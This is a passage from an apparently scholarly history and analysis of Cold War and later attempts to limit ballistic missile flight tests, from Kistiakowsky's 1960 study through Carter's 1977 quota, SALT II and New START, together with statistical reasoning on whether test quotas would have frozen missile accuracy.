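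Analysts constructed all the American estimates of the SS-19's accuracy in much the same way, from radar tracks, intercepted signals and assumptions. The Soviet documents support the CIA's estimate of 435 yards over its rival's 325, and rule out the 250 metres that had alarmed Washington, unless the Soviet engineers were badly wrong about their own missile. Those engineers also constructed their figures, from their own test flights and models, but they knew where they had been aiming.

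## Who tried to halt the rise in accuracy, and what came of it?

Engineers learned how to measure and improve a missile's accuracy largely by flying it, so people who wanted to stop the improvement often tried to ban or limit test flights. Others tried to freeze missile designs or to persuade Congress not to fund better guidance. These efforts lasted about half a century, and the first began before any American ICBM had flown on inertial guidance alone.

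### Too early to stop

In March 1958 the Eisenhower administration studied whether it could monitor an agreement on long-range rocket tests. Two years later the president's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, reported on whether a ban or limit on the tests would benefit American security. Lay circulated the report to the National Security Council, along with two memoranda from the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposing any limit (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1960).

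Kistiakowsky's group thought monitoring was feasible. About 15 radars, four or five inside the communist bloc, could detect any missile from the bloc that rose above 75 nautical miles. The system would cost around $300 million and take two and a half years to install. It would miss engine tests on the ground and some very short or very flat flights, but a government would probably not risk cheating if it could not predict which tests the radars would catch. Space rockets were a harder problem because a country could keep improving its missiles through its space programme, and inspectors could slow this but not stop it.

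The group called Soviet CEP probably the most sensitive number in the study. Greater accuracy would help the Soviet Union more, because American silos would be easy to find, while the United States did not know where many Soviet missiles would be. The group reasoned that testing would make both countries safer until about 1963, because it would let them develop missiles that could move around or survive in hardened silos. After that, more tests would mainly improve guidance, which would undo that protection. A ban from January 1963 would slow the improvement in Soviet accuracy without stopping it, but the group could not say whether a ban would be to America's advantage overall.

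The Joint Chiefs, who had fewer doubts, wrote that a ban before 1965 would leave Minuteman, Polaris and Titan unfinished, and that nobody could judge what the balance of forces would be after that. They concluded that the United States should propose no limit to take effect "at any foreseeable date", and testing continued. Some of their technical worries were reasonable, since large solid-fuel rockets were still new. But their argument ruled out every date, because any ban would either interrupt programmes or be too far ahead for its effects to be judged.

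In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the American and Soviet alliances explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. Taken literally, this would have kept American ICBMs at a CEP of more than a kilometre, since Minuteman II was not yet in service. The Soviet Union refused, objecting to inspections without disarmament. It was also far behind, with 190 ICBMs to the United States' 834 in the middle of that year (Potter 1977, *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*).

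It is also unclear how much Washington expected from the offer. Halperin (1983), who worked on arms control in the Pentagon under Johnson, recalls in *Arms Control* that American disarmament proposals of the period usually contained a "joker", most often a demand for intrusive inspection, which ensured that Moscow would say no. He writes that even at the end of Johnson's presidency, officials did not accept that they should consider possible agreements when deciding which weapons to deploy. The Air Force went ahead with Minuteman II.

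### The tests of multiple warheads

A few years later, MIRVs gave critics a stronger case for stopping tests. Herbert Scoville, a former senior CIA official, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States could observe Soviet MIRV tests from a distance but could not see how many warheads a deployed missile carried. According to Potter, Scoville thought that even inspectors would need to look inside the nose cone or hold a device such as an X-ray machine close to it. Neither country was likely to allow either, so a ban had to come before the tests were complete.

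The United States first flew MIRVed missiles in August 1968. In June 1969 Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, introduced a resolution calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend MIRV tests. The Senate passed a broader version in April 1970 by 72 votes to 6, but it was only advisory, and the administration kept testing. Potter notes that supporters of MIRVs defended them as a cheap way to cover more targets, insurance against Soviet missile defences and a bargaining chip. They rarely disputed the main charge, that MIRVs threatened silos.

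At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in the spring of 1970, the United States proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. The American plan would have left the United States with a nearly finished weapon and the Soviet Union with an untested one. The Soviet plan would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the United States could not have checked what Soviet factories were making. Neither side accepted the other's plan, and Minuteman III entered service that June.

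The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs or accuracy. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared to explain the agreement, American officials presented the freeze as a way to stop a growing Soviet lead in launchers from threatening the American lead in weapons. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973.

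Potter did not think the failure to secure the ban was a disaster, because he thought MIRVs on submarines had made deterrence more stable by increasing the number of warheads that would survive an attack. He wanted to ban them only from silos, where they were most accurate and most vulnerable. But both countries would still have faced the problem of getting rid of weapons they had already tested.

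### A promise to Senator Brooke

Brooke also opposed improvements in accuracy directly. In autumn 1969 the Air Force's chief of staff, General John Ryan, told Congress that the service was working on a warhead that could destroy hard targets. Brooke asked President Nixon whether this was national policy. Nixon replied on 29 December that the United States had no current programme to develop a MIRV with that capability. The administration had just cancelled the star tracker for Poseidon, so the answer seemed credible.

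The promise affected what officials could ask for. In 1971 the administration opposed an amendment by Senator James Buckley that would have funded more accurate warheads, and the Senate rejected it. In 1972 Congress refused a small request for a re-entry vehicle designed for hard targets. The guidance sphere later used in the MX missile survived these years as a measuring device. But Nixon had promised only not to seek a particular capability, and Minuteman III was already much more accurate than its predecessor.

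The promise lapsed in 1974, when James Schlesinger announced his limited nuclear options and asked for money to improve Minuteman III. Brooke's main ally was now Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on military research. They tried to remove the money for greater accuracy and larger warheads but lost by about a dozen votes, and lost again in 1975 by about ten.

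The two senators had more success opposing the basing of MX. In 1976 Congress refused to pay for putting the new missile in fixed silos, where it would be a tempting target. This delayed the programme while the Air Force looked for a way to hide the missile, but it did not affect the missile's guidance. Both senators lost their seats in November 1978.

### Six flights a year

Soon after Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, he made the most specific offer to limit missile tests that either superpower ever made. On 21 March his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, described it to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as a freeze on new types of ICBM with a matching limit on tests. Dobrynin objected that the offer was one-sided, according to his record of the conversation (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977).

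Vance handed the text to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Moscow a week later. The Soviet transcript, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), reproduces it in full. It would have allowed each country six flight tests of existing ICBMs and six of submarine missiles a year, and banned both from modifying their existing ICBMs or developing, testing or deploying new ones. The United States would have given up MX and all improvements to Minuteman and Titan II. The Soviet Union would have given up improvements to the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, its new ICBMs with multiple warheads.

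If both countries had kept to these terms, neither could have openly put a better guidance system into an ICBM. Whether a limit of six flights a year would have frozen accuracy is a separate technical question. The offer also included large cuts. It would have allowed only 150 of the largest missiles, of which the Soviet Union was entitled to about 300 and the United States had none. It would have limited ICBMs with multiple warheads to 550, exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs the United States had.

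On 30 March, Carter (1977) told reporters in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union* that the package was fair and balanced, and claimed the unanimous support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, his Secretary of Defense and key members of Congress. In 1960, when American missiles were unproven, the Chiefs had opposed any limit on tests. By 1977 American missiles were more accurate than Soviet ones, and a freeze would have preserved that lead.

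The Soviet Union had reason to see Carter's offer differently, because the strictest terms applied to ICBMs. By Potter's figures, ICBMs made up about 64 per cent of Soviet missile launchers and long-range bombers in 1975, and 49 per cent of American ones. The text did not ban new submarine missiles, so the United States could have continued with Trident, although the test quota would have slowed it. Moscow would also have had to abandon the more accurate versions of its new missiles about six months before their first flights.

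When Gromyko received the text, he promised an official reply later but did not comment on the test quota. He talked instead about cruise missiles, the Soviet Backfire bomber and the terms that President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974. He complained that the next American government might throw out everything the two sides had agreed, just as this one had. In remarks published by the American Presidency Project, Vance reported that Brezhnev had found the whole proposal "one-sided and unfair". The Soviets also rejected the alternative Vance had brought, a treaty based on Vladivostok that would leave cruise missiles and the Backfire for later.

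There is little sign that either government gave the quota itself much thought. On 11 April, two weeks after Vance had proposed six tests a year, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, circulated the decisions of a meeting that reviewed the talks. This memorandum, the White House's *SALT and Other Arms Control Issues Addressed in Moscow* (1977), orders an analysis of how many tests would be appropriate and what should count as a test. Staff may have done some earlier work on the figure of six, but officials had evidently not settled the details before they proposed it to Moscow.

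Carter also decided against offering the test quota separately. He told reporters that the Soviet Union tended to take the parts of a package it liked and keep bargaining over the rest. This was a sensible negotiating rule, but it meant the quota could survive only if Moscow also accepted deep cuts. In Geneva in May, Gromyko again called the March proposals one-sided, according to the *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The negotiators went back to a treaty based on the Vladivostok numbers.

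### One new missile each

The two sides later switched positions on new missiles. The Press (1978), a New Zealand newspaper, reported in July that the Soviet Union had proposed a ban on all new types of missile until 1985. The Americans declined because they wanted to be able to deploy MX. By then the Soviet Union had its new generation of ICBMs in service and the United States did not. Each side most favored a freeze when it had just finished building something, which is partly why no freeze ever suited both.

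Carter and Brezhnev signed the second SALT treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. The table compares it with Carter's first offer.

| | Offer of March 1977 | SALT II, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| ICBMs with multiple warheads | 550 | 820 |
| Largest Soviet ICBMs | 150 | 308 |
| New types of ICBM | None | One for each side |
| Changes to existing ICBMs | Banned | Allowed within limits on size and weight |
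| Flight tests a year | Six ICBMs and six submarine missiles | No general limit |

Under SALT II, an ICBM counted as a new type if it differed from existing missiles in its number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry. The negotiators chose features that the other side could observe. A better gyroscope changes none of them, so either country could put new guidance into an old missile without breaking the treaty. The treaty allowed each country one new type, and the United States used its allowance for MX, which Carter had approved for full development less than two weeks before the signing. The treaty also did not prevent a more accurate submarine missile.

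Flight tests did matter in SALT II for counting and checking missiles. In 1975 the Soviet Union agreed to count every missile of a type as MIRVed if it had tested that type with multiple warheads even once. Gromyko reminded Vance in 1977 that this had been a difficult concession. Until near the end, the negotiators also argued about the coded radio signals from Soviet tests, which could keep the United States from checking a missile's features. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* reported that Vance wanted the treaty to ban such coding. The final text prohibited it when it impeded verification.

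Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the SALT II treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Senate never approved it. Both countries still broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

### The freeze movement

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. The proposal led to one of the largest protest movements in American history. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn nine states held referendums on a freeze, and voters in eight of them supported it. President Reagan opposed a freeze because he thought it would preserve Soviet advantages.

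On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Twenty days later it voted by 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile, including its flight tests. Some members who voted for both had accepted MX in return for a promise that Reagan would negotiate seriously. The missile flew for the first time in June, and the Senate rejected the freeze in October. In 1984 supporters in Congress proposed cutting off money for testing warheads and ballistic missiles as long as the Soviet Union stopped testing them too, but this narrower measure did not pass.

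The best opportunity to block Trident II by treaty came from Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* lists, among the Soviet proposals of autumn 1985, a ban on all delivery systems not flight-tested by the day a treaty was signed. Trident II first flew in January 1987, so a treaty signed before then would have stopped it. The Soviet Union's own most accurate missile, the R-36M2, had not flown either, although Moscow might have argued that it was only a modification. The Reagan administration did not want to give up Trident II, and the Soviet offer also depended on limits on American missile defence.

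Protesters then tried to stop the tests physically. Several thousand people demonstrated at Cape Canaveral around the time of the first flight, and police arrested many who entered the base. In July 1989 Greenpeace sailed into the safety zone around a submarine and made the Navy postpone a launch. When Greenpeace tried again in December, Navy ships rammed its vessel, and the submarine fired its missile the same day. The missile entered service in 1990.

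One agreement of the period did stop flight tests. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including all testing of them. The United States therefore destroyed its Pershing II missiles, whose homing warheads made them far more accurate than any ICBM. The treaty was meant to remove a class of weapons from Europe. Because both countries were willing to give up the missiles entirely, nobody had to define or measure their accuracy. The ban lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019.

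### Abolishing the missiles

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed eliminating all American and Soviet ballistic missiles within ten years. The summit failed because he and Gorbachev could not agree on missile defence. Few officials in Washington regretted the failure, since the missiles were central to American strategy.

The Federation of American Scientists, a group that lobbies on science and security, revived the idea of eliminating ballistic missiles after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its *Revisiting Zero Ballistic Missiles* (1992) includes a draft treaty under which the United States and Russia would first destroy half their missiles of every type. Every signatory would agree to eliminate its remaining missiles once the countries that threatened it did the same. A new international agency would inspect space launches to check that nobody was hiding a weapons programme.

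Countries could keep nuclear bombers, which take hours to reach their targets. This was meant to give leaders more time in a crisis and make cheating less dangerous, since a few hidden missiles could not easily destroy a bomber force. The group also argued that flight tests are highly visible, and that a country new to missiles would need quite a few to build a useful threat. The physicist Sidney Drell supported the general idea, as did Richard Perle, who had been one of the Reagan administration's leading sceptics of arms control.

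Abolishing intercontinental missiles would have ended the rise in their accuracy. But by 1992 supporters of abolition were more concerned about missiles spreading to other countries than about those already in silos, and the governments that had missiles had little interest in giving them up. In *Step-By-Step Control Over Ballistic and Cruise Missiles* (1998), the former American diplomat Jonathan Dean wrote that there was no global treaty limiting missiles, mainly because the United States still based its deterrent on them. Russia, Britain, France and China seemed content to do the same. Since 1987 a group of supplier countries had restricted exports of missile technology, but it had placed no limits on its members' own missiles.

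### Congress and the ten-metre warhead

In its budget request for 2003, the Navy asked for money for Enhanced Effectiveness, a project to develop the guided re-entry vehicle for Trident that was meant to achieve a CEP of about ten metres. Congress declined to fund it, and the Navy continued with only limited studies.

The idea returned in 2006 as Conventional Trident Modification. The Pentagon wanted to put non-nuclear warheads on two missiles in each submarine so that it could strike a distant target, such as a terrorist meeting, within an hour. A warhead without a nuclear explosive has to land within metres of its target. The administration asked for about $127 million in the first year. Congress withheld most of it and the following year redirected the money to a general fund for long-range conventional weapons.

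This was the most lasting refusal to pay for greater accuracy in the history of American long-range missiles. Legislators worried less about counterforce than that Russia could not tell a conventional Trident from a nuclear one and might think a nuclear attack had begun. The Navy also had less at stake than the Air Force did with Minuteman III. Its existing missile did everything its war plans required, and from 2009 the new fuze increased the threat to silos anyway.

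### Treaties, budgets and loss of interest

No treaty in force has limited the accuracy of American or Soviet long-range missiles, or how many times either country could test an existing type. The INF Treaty shows that a ban on flight tests was possible when both governments were willing to give up the missiles concerned, but they were never willing to give up ICBMs. Halperin thought that arms control succeeded only when a powerful official with the president's support was determined to get an agreement and could override the bureaucracy, as Robert McNamara and Henry Kissinger had at different times. Limits on flight tests never had such a sponsor for long. Carter came closest, but he dropped the idea within months.

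Congress did more, because its refusals affected actual hardware, but most lasted only until the next administration asked again or the services found another justification. The star tracker cut from Poseidon in 1969 was in service on Trident I ten years later. The Air Force had money for better Minuteman III guidance within five years of Nixon's promise. Refusals lasted longest when the service did not much want the device, and the Air Force, which wanted accuracy badly, was rarely refused for long.

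Loss of interest probably did the most to halt the rise in accuracy. The CEP of American long-range missiles has changed little since about 1990, a much longer pause than any vote in Congress produced. Arms control may have contributed indirectly, because the agreements of 1987 and 1991 helped to end the rivalry that had justified the spending. But the Soviet collapse would have removed much of the need for greater accuracy even without them, and enthusiasm for another generation of guidance had begun to fade before either agreement. Restraint that came from loss of interest is also the easiest to reverse, since no government has promised to maintain it.

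### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for the exchange of data from up to five test flights a year. It did not limit accuracy or the number of tests, but its expiry made future changes in accuracy harder for the other side to observe.

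Advance notice of missile tests, a small part of Carter's 1977 diplomacy, has outlasted all the treaties that limited long-range forces. When Carter announced that Moscow had not accepted his package, he also said that experts from both sides would discuss giving perhaps 24 hours' notice of tests. The two countries signed an agreement to do this in 1988, and it has no expiry date.

The United States now also tests fewer missiles than Carter's quota would have allowed. The Air Force usually flies three or four Minuteman IIIs a year, because the missiles are old and the supply is limited. A quota of six a year would matter again once Sentinel starts flying, because a new American ICBM usually has 25 to 30 early test flights, which would take four or five years under the quota.

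## Would limits on flight tests have frozen accuracy?

In his 1987 chapter "Missile Accuracy", Donald MacKenzie argued that a limit on flight tests might end the rise in accuracy. Guidance engineers had begun to say that they could gain little more by refining gyroscopes and accelerometers. He reasoned that a CEP far below 100 metres would therefore require a warhead that steers itself to the target on the way down, and that engineers would have to fly such a warhead many times before it worked reliably. A total ban on flight tests would prevent those flights, and a well-designed partial ban might do the same.

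Whether a ban on flight tests would have frozen accuracy depends on when it was imposed. In 1960 inertial instruments were still improving fast, and much of that work took place in laboratories, so George Kistiakowsky's group expected a ban to slow the improvement in Soviet accuracy but not to stop it. By 1987 laboratories had made most of the gains they could, and a ban would have ended flight tests, the only method still likely to bring large ones. But as MacKenzie acknowledged, accuracy was already high by then. If it had been frozen at 100 metres, a half-megaton warhead would still have been almost certain to destroy a 2,000-psi silo.

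### What six flights can show

President Carter's 1977 offer would have allowed each country six ICBM flights a year. By the earlier formula, CEP/(2√n), six unbiased shots would measure the CEP with a standard error of 20 per cent. If the measured CEP were 200 metres, the true figure would probably be between 120 and 280 metres.

It is harder to compare two designs, because both measurements are uncertain. Suppose that engineers hope a new accelerometer has cut the CEP by 20 per cent. They fire n missiles with the old instrument and n with the new one. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either measurement, and they want the improvement to be twice as large as this:

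0.2 = 2 × √2 × 1/(2√n), so n = 50

They would need 100 flights, which would take nearly 17 years under Carter's quota. Even then they would have only a 50% chance of a clear result, because random variation would put the measured gain below the threshold about as often as above it.

Large improvements take far fewer test flights to detect. By a similar calculation, a design that halved the CEP would need only four or five flights of each version. A missile with a CEP of 100 metres puts a warhead within ten metres of the aim point about once in 145 shots, so three such hits in a row by a new steering warhead could not plausibly be luck.

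This arithmetic is a problem for MacKenzie's argument. Under a quota, engineers could not have detected the small gains from better instruments, which he thought were nearly over, but they could have detected the large gain he expected from warheads that steer. The quota would still have slowed work on those warheads, because new devices fail and engineers with six flights a year learn slowly from the failures, especially if they have to use some of those flights to check missiles already in silos.

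### What the impact point leaves out

The calculation so far assumes that engineers learn only where each warhead landed. This gives them two numbers, the distance long or short and the distance left or right, and each is the sum of many errors. Bomb designers have the same problem. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories, one of whom called most test data "an integrated result". He said that several different models could explain the total, and that a model that fitted one set of circumstances might be completely wrong in another.

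Measurements made during the flight can separate the errors. Take an accelerometer that reads too high by 5 millionths of a g throughout a three-minute boost. By the error budget for a 100-metre missile, this moves the impact by 53 metres. With a CEP of 100 metres, the standard deviation in any one direction is 85 metres, so the engineers would need about ten shots to notice the shift:

n = (2 × 85/53)² ≈ 10

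They would still not know what had caused it. By the time the engine stops, the same fault puts the missile about 80 centimetres from the position its instruments indicate. Satellite tracking like SATRACK's would reveal an error of that size in a single flight.

Each kind of fault also produces its own pattern of error. A constant accelerometer error makes the speed error grow in proportion to time. A drifting gyroscope steadily tilts the platform, so the speed error grows roughly with the square of time. An error in the initial heading gives the missile a sideways speed proportional to the speed it has gained.

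Even with in-flight data, engineers need repeated flights to learn how much accelerometers vary across the fleet, because each flight measures the accelerometer in only one missile, which cannot be flown again. With n flights, the relative standard error of the estimated spread is 1/√(2n), or 29 per cent for six flights. But engineers can measure hundreds of accelerometers on the bench and use flights only to check that the bench results hold inside a missile. Six flights a year may be enough for that.

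The Navy's SATRACK system did this kind of analysis for Trident I while diplomats were discussing quotas. To freeze accuracy, a quota would therefore have had to restrict the measuring equipment as well as the number of launches. Restricting the equipment would have been hard to reconcile with verification, because each side relied on the other's broadcast telemetry to check what the other was testing.

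### Testing without flying

Engineers can imitate much of a missile's boost phase without a rocket. Draper, Charles Stark Draper's old laboratory, reports doing this for the rebuilt Trident II guidance system. A pod on the wing of an F-15E fighter carried the guidance system, satellite navigation receivers and a second inertial unit for comparison. The pilot flew turns, dives, climbs and sudden changes of speed to subject the instruments to forces like those in a missile. Engineers used a centrifuge for sustained acceleration and a shaking machine for vibration.

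According to Draper, the results gave the Navy enough confidence to make the first test flights from a submarine. Every earlier system had first gone through a series of launches from land, and Draper says skipping those launches saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Draper is advertising its own method, and the Navy still made the submarine flights. But this is good evidence that ground and aircraft tests can replace some of the flights a new guidance system once needed.

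Centrifuge and aircraft tests cannot replace all missile flight tests. In a missile accurate to 100 metres, the accelerometers can err by only about one part in a million of a five-g acceleration. To produce five g on a ten-metre arm, a centrifuge has to turn about 21 times a minute. Acceleration equals the radius times the square of the rotation rate, so to know it to one part in a million, engineers must know the length of the arm to ten micrometres while the load is stretching it. The centrifuge also subjects the gyroscopes to a fast rotation that no missile undergoes during boost. An aircraft avoids the rotation but can't sustain a rocket's acceleration for three minutes.

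To imitate a flight, Draper's engineers also needed to know its loads and vibrations, which they took from earlier flights or from simulations. A country that had stopped flight tests could still reproduce the conditions of its old flights, but it would have to guess how a new rocket would shake its instruments. Simulation has the same limit, because a computer model can only combine figures that somebody has measured.

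Re-entry is the hardest phase of flight to reproduce. No wind tunnel combines the speed, heat and duration of a full descent, so MacKenzie's argument is strongest for warheads that steer during re-entry. Rockets smaller than an ICBM can partly substitute for full flight tests. In the 1950s the US Air Force's X-17 research rocket climbed, turned over and fired its upper stages downwards to drive a model nose cone into the atmosphere at high speed. A treaty that covered only long-range missiles would have left such tests legal.

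Space launches are a larger gap in limits on flight tests, because they also test guidance well. A speed error of one centimetre per second at engine cut-off moves an ICBM's impact by about 60 metres. The same error in launching a satellite into low orbit changes its orbital period, so within a day the satellite drifts about 2.6 kilometres from its expected position, which any tracking station can measure.

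The study that Lay circulated in 1960 named guidance accuracy and experience with large rocket engines as the two benefits that missiles would gain from a space programme. To limit these benefits, it proposed that each side announce every space launch in advance, let the other inspect the vehicle and its equipment, and share the results. An international space authority would have reduced the benefits further. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would create pressure to disclose everything that space vehicles discovered. They had reason to worry because the United States was about to begin photographing the Soviet Union from orbit.

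According to the study, a new guidance system tested only in space would not be as good as one tested in a missile. There would be "greatly reduced confidence" in it, though perhaps still enough for a government to deploy it.

Better substitutes for flight tests also make any fixed quota less restrictive over time. In 1960 the Joint Chiefs reported that developing Titan alone would take 98 flights, or more than 16 years at six a year. A new American ICBM of the early 1980s needed less than a third as many, so a quota that would have crippled Titan would only have delayed the later missile.

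### Four kinds of limit

The table compares four limits as they might have worked if both superpowers had accepted them in the late 1970s. The last column is a judgement based on the technology of that period.

| Limit | Checking from outside | Main ways round it | Probable effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban on flights | Good, except for space launches | Bench tests, aircraft, space rockets | No new missiles in practice; small gains from software |
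| Six flights a year | Good | More measurements on each flight | New missiles arrive years later |
| No new types | Good for size, poor for guidance | Better guidance in old missiles | No MX or Trident II; Minuteman III still improves |
| No steering warheads | Good for large manoeuvres, poor for small ones | Tests on aircraft or short-range missiles | Little at first; blocks the route to ten metres |

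A total ban is the simplest limit to define. Kistiakowsky's group pointed out that a launch, particularly from a submarine, may leave nothing at the site for inspectors to find later, so a test has to be detected during the flight. The 15 radars that could watch the communist bloc would not have seen tests on the open ocean. A worldwide network would have needed about 100 radars and cost around $2 billion, nearly seven times as much as the 15. The group mentioned satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust as a possible alternative, but could not say when they would work. American satellites of this kind were watching for launches by the early 1970s, so when Carter made his offer, neither side could have counted on hiding a full-range test.

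A missile on a very flat path could have avoided the radars by staying below their 75-mile floor for as far as 3,000 nautical miles. But it would have needed a heavier nose cone to survive the heat, and probably guidance during the final descent. This way of cheating would have defeated its own purpose, because it would probably have required a steering warhead before any secret test could take place.

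Observers could use the same equipment to count flights and check a quota. A quota would appeal to the armed services because crews could still fire real missiles. The Joint Chiefs complained in 1960 that a ban would reduce crew training to "dry runs". But each country would decide how to use its six flights, and one that cared most about accuracy could use them all to test a new guidance system.

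A ban on new types would have stopped the two most accurate American missiles from flying. But like SALT II, it would have left both countries free to put better guidance into existing missiles. Minuteman III's gains between 1975 and 1983 would have been legal, and they made up more than half of the American improvement between 1975 and 1990.

A ban on steering warheads matches MacKenzie's argument most closely, and it would have cost the armed services least, since they could have kept testing everything they already had. It would have been harder to check than it first appears. To correct a miss of 100 metres during the last ten seconds of descent, a warhead needs a sideways acceleration of only 2 metres per second per second:

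100 = ½ × a × 10², so a = 2 m/s², or 0.2 g

A distant radar would struggle to distinguish such a gentle push from the effects of a strong wind or an unevenly burned nose cone. Large manoeuvres are much easier to see. The warhead of Pershing II, the most accurate ballistic missile of its time, pulled up sharply during its descent to slow down before its radar scanned for the target, and an observer could hardly have missed this manoeuvre.

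The negotiators would also have had to decide what counted as steering. In the 1970s the US Navy developed a manoeuvring warhead for Trident I, the Mark 500, to dodge missile defences, not to improve accuracy. A treaty that allowed it would have let engineers practise controlling a warhead at re-entry speed, but banning it would have needed the support of officials who cared about evading defences and not about destroying silos.

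The Joint Chiefs had identified another gap in 1960, since engineers could refine guidance for the final descent by launching test vehicles from aircraft that flew below radar coverage. Shorter-range missiles offered an easier way. China later used them to develop great precision, and a ban on steering in long-range tests would not have covered that work. The chance to impose such a ban has since mostly passed. Russia announced in 2019 that it had deployed Avangard, a long-range weapon that glides and manoeuvres through the atmosphere.

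The best combination around 1977 would probably have been a small quota of flight tests, a ban on new types, and a ban on steering warheads. Carter's proposal included the quota and the ban on new types for ICBMs. It would still have allowed steering warheads, the route to accuracy that MacKenzie thought mattered most, but a quota of six tests would have slowed progress by that route.

### Doubt and the first strike

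MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) also suggests that test limits could "soften" the accuracy of existing missiles, even if the hardware stayed the same. A CEP is a claim that people support with tests, and confidence in it weakens if the tests stop. Supporters of a test ban argued that this doubt would discourage a first strike much more than it would weaken retaliation, because a first strike, unlike retaliation, needs nearly everything to work.

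The numbers support them. Suppose a country has a well-tested force with a CEP of 100 metres and 90 per cent reliability. After some years without flights, its planners can't rule out a CEP of 200 metres and 60 per cent reliability. The table uses the earlier formula, with a destruction radius of 300 metres for a silo and 5 kilometres for a city. It assumes that failures are independent.

| | 100 m, 90% reliable | 200 m, 60% reliable |
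|---|---|---|
| Silos surviving out of 1,000, two warheads at each | 10 | 277 |
| City aim points devastated by 100 warheads | 90 | 60 |

In the worse case, 27 times as many silos survive, while retaliation loses a third of its effect but still devastates 60 places. Sending three warheads at each silo instead of two would leave about 146 silos, but the attack would use another 1,000 warheads.

Reliability figures as low as 60 per cent are plausible when tests are few. A missile with a true reliability of 61 per cent would pass six tests in a row about once in twenty tries, so a military planner who had seen only six successes could not rule out a figure that low.

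Critics of test limits can make three serious objections, the first of which is about reliability. The Joint Chiefs thought that a lack of flights would leave "questionable confidence in the whole weapons system", and a government that doubts its deterrent may build more missiles or put more warheads on each target. It may also be unable to find faults caused by age. When Minuteman II's guidance failed in the 1960s, the Air Force had already learned how much could go wrong while briefings remained optimistic. Allowing a few flights a year would answer most of this objection, because they would expose severe faults, though not minor ones.

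The second problem is cheating. Test limits would restrain an attacker by leaving it unsure of its missiles' accuracy, so a country that tested in secret would gain confidence in its missiles that its rival had given up. It would have to hide whole flights from satellites, though. Work on the ground would be easier to hide, but it would leave the questions about re-entry unanswered.

The third objection is that test limits lock in whatever advantage exists when they begin. They also leave more doubt about some missiles than others. Kistiakowsky's study concluded that under a ban from January 1961, the United States would have high confidence in only one ICBM, the radio-guided Atlas. It would have less confidence in Polaris and least in a protected, fully inertial Atlas. The missile the country trusted most would have been the most exposed to attack, while the submarine missile, the safest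 kind of deterrent, would have been in doubt. An early ban would therefore have made a first strike more tempting. By the late 1970s both countries had well-tested submarine missiles, and this objection was mainly about relative advantage.

Supporters of test limits tended to overlook that an attacker's doubts about its own missiles do not necessarily reassure the defender. American agencies disagreed about the accuracy of the SS-19 even though they could watch its tests. With fewer tests to watch, the range of plausible estimates would have widened, and cautious officials would have planned against the lowest CEP in that range. A test limit might have made war less likely in a crisis without making Washington or Moscow feel any safer.

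### After the last nuclear explosion

The United States has kept its bombs and warheads without explosive testing since September 1992, when it carried out its last underground nuclear test. Bombs and missiles differ, but designers of both had relied on tests to check what their theories predicted.

The interviews by MacKenzie and Spinardi show how much weapon designers depended on test explosions. Their computer programs had between 100,000 and a million lines but still left out important physics. Designers used a new program only after it had reproduced the results of earlier tests, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. The hardest process to model was boosting, in which fusion gas inside a fission bomb increases its power. Boosting begins only once the explosion is under way, so no laboratory experiment could reproduce it. Many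 designers dreaded having to certify weapons by computer alone.

For more than thirty years after 1992, however, the laboratory heads reported that the American stockpile was safe and reliable and did not need nuclear tests. The government paid for faster computers, giant lasers and experiments with plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. Engineers refurbished old warheads, but no warhead with an untested kind of nuclear explosive entered service. The test moratorium seems to have done much more to freeze new design than to weaken confidence in old designs.

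This result supports one half of MacKenzie's case. If missiles followed the same pattern, a flight-test ban would have stopped new missiles but done little to reduce confidence in Minuteman III. The evidence about confidence is weaker than it looks, though, because it comes from people whose job was to certify the weapons. The certainty trough implies that the programs' designers may have been less sure than their directors.

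A ban on flight tests would have frozen inertial guidance less firmly than a ban on nuclear tests freezes bomb design, because guidance tests have better substitutes. An engineer can run a gyroscope for years and then take it apart, while a bomb is destroyed when it is tested. Steering during re-entry is closer to boosting a fission bomb, because the conditions for each exist only in the real event.

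Weapons designers also found other ways to make the stockpile more effective. After 1992, the new fuze made Trident's 100-kiloton warheads much better at destroying silos, without any nuclear test explosions. A limit on one kind of test gives engineers a reason to work on the parts they can still test. Similarly, Kistiakowsky's group warned in 1960 that a ban on ballistic missile tests might revive interest in low-flying cruise missiles.

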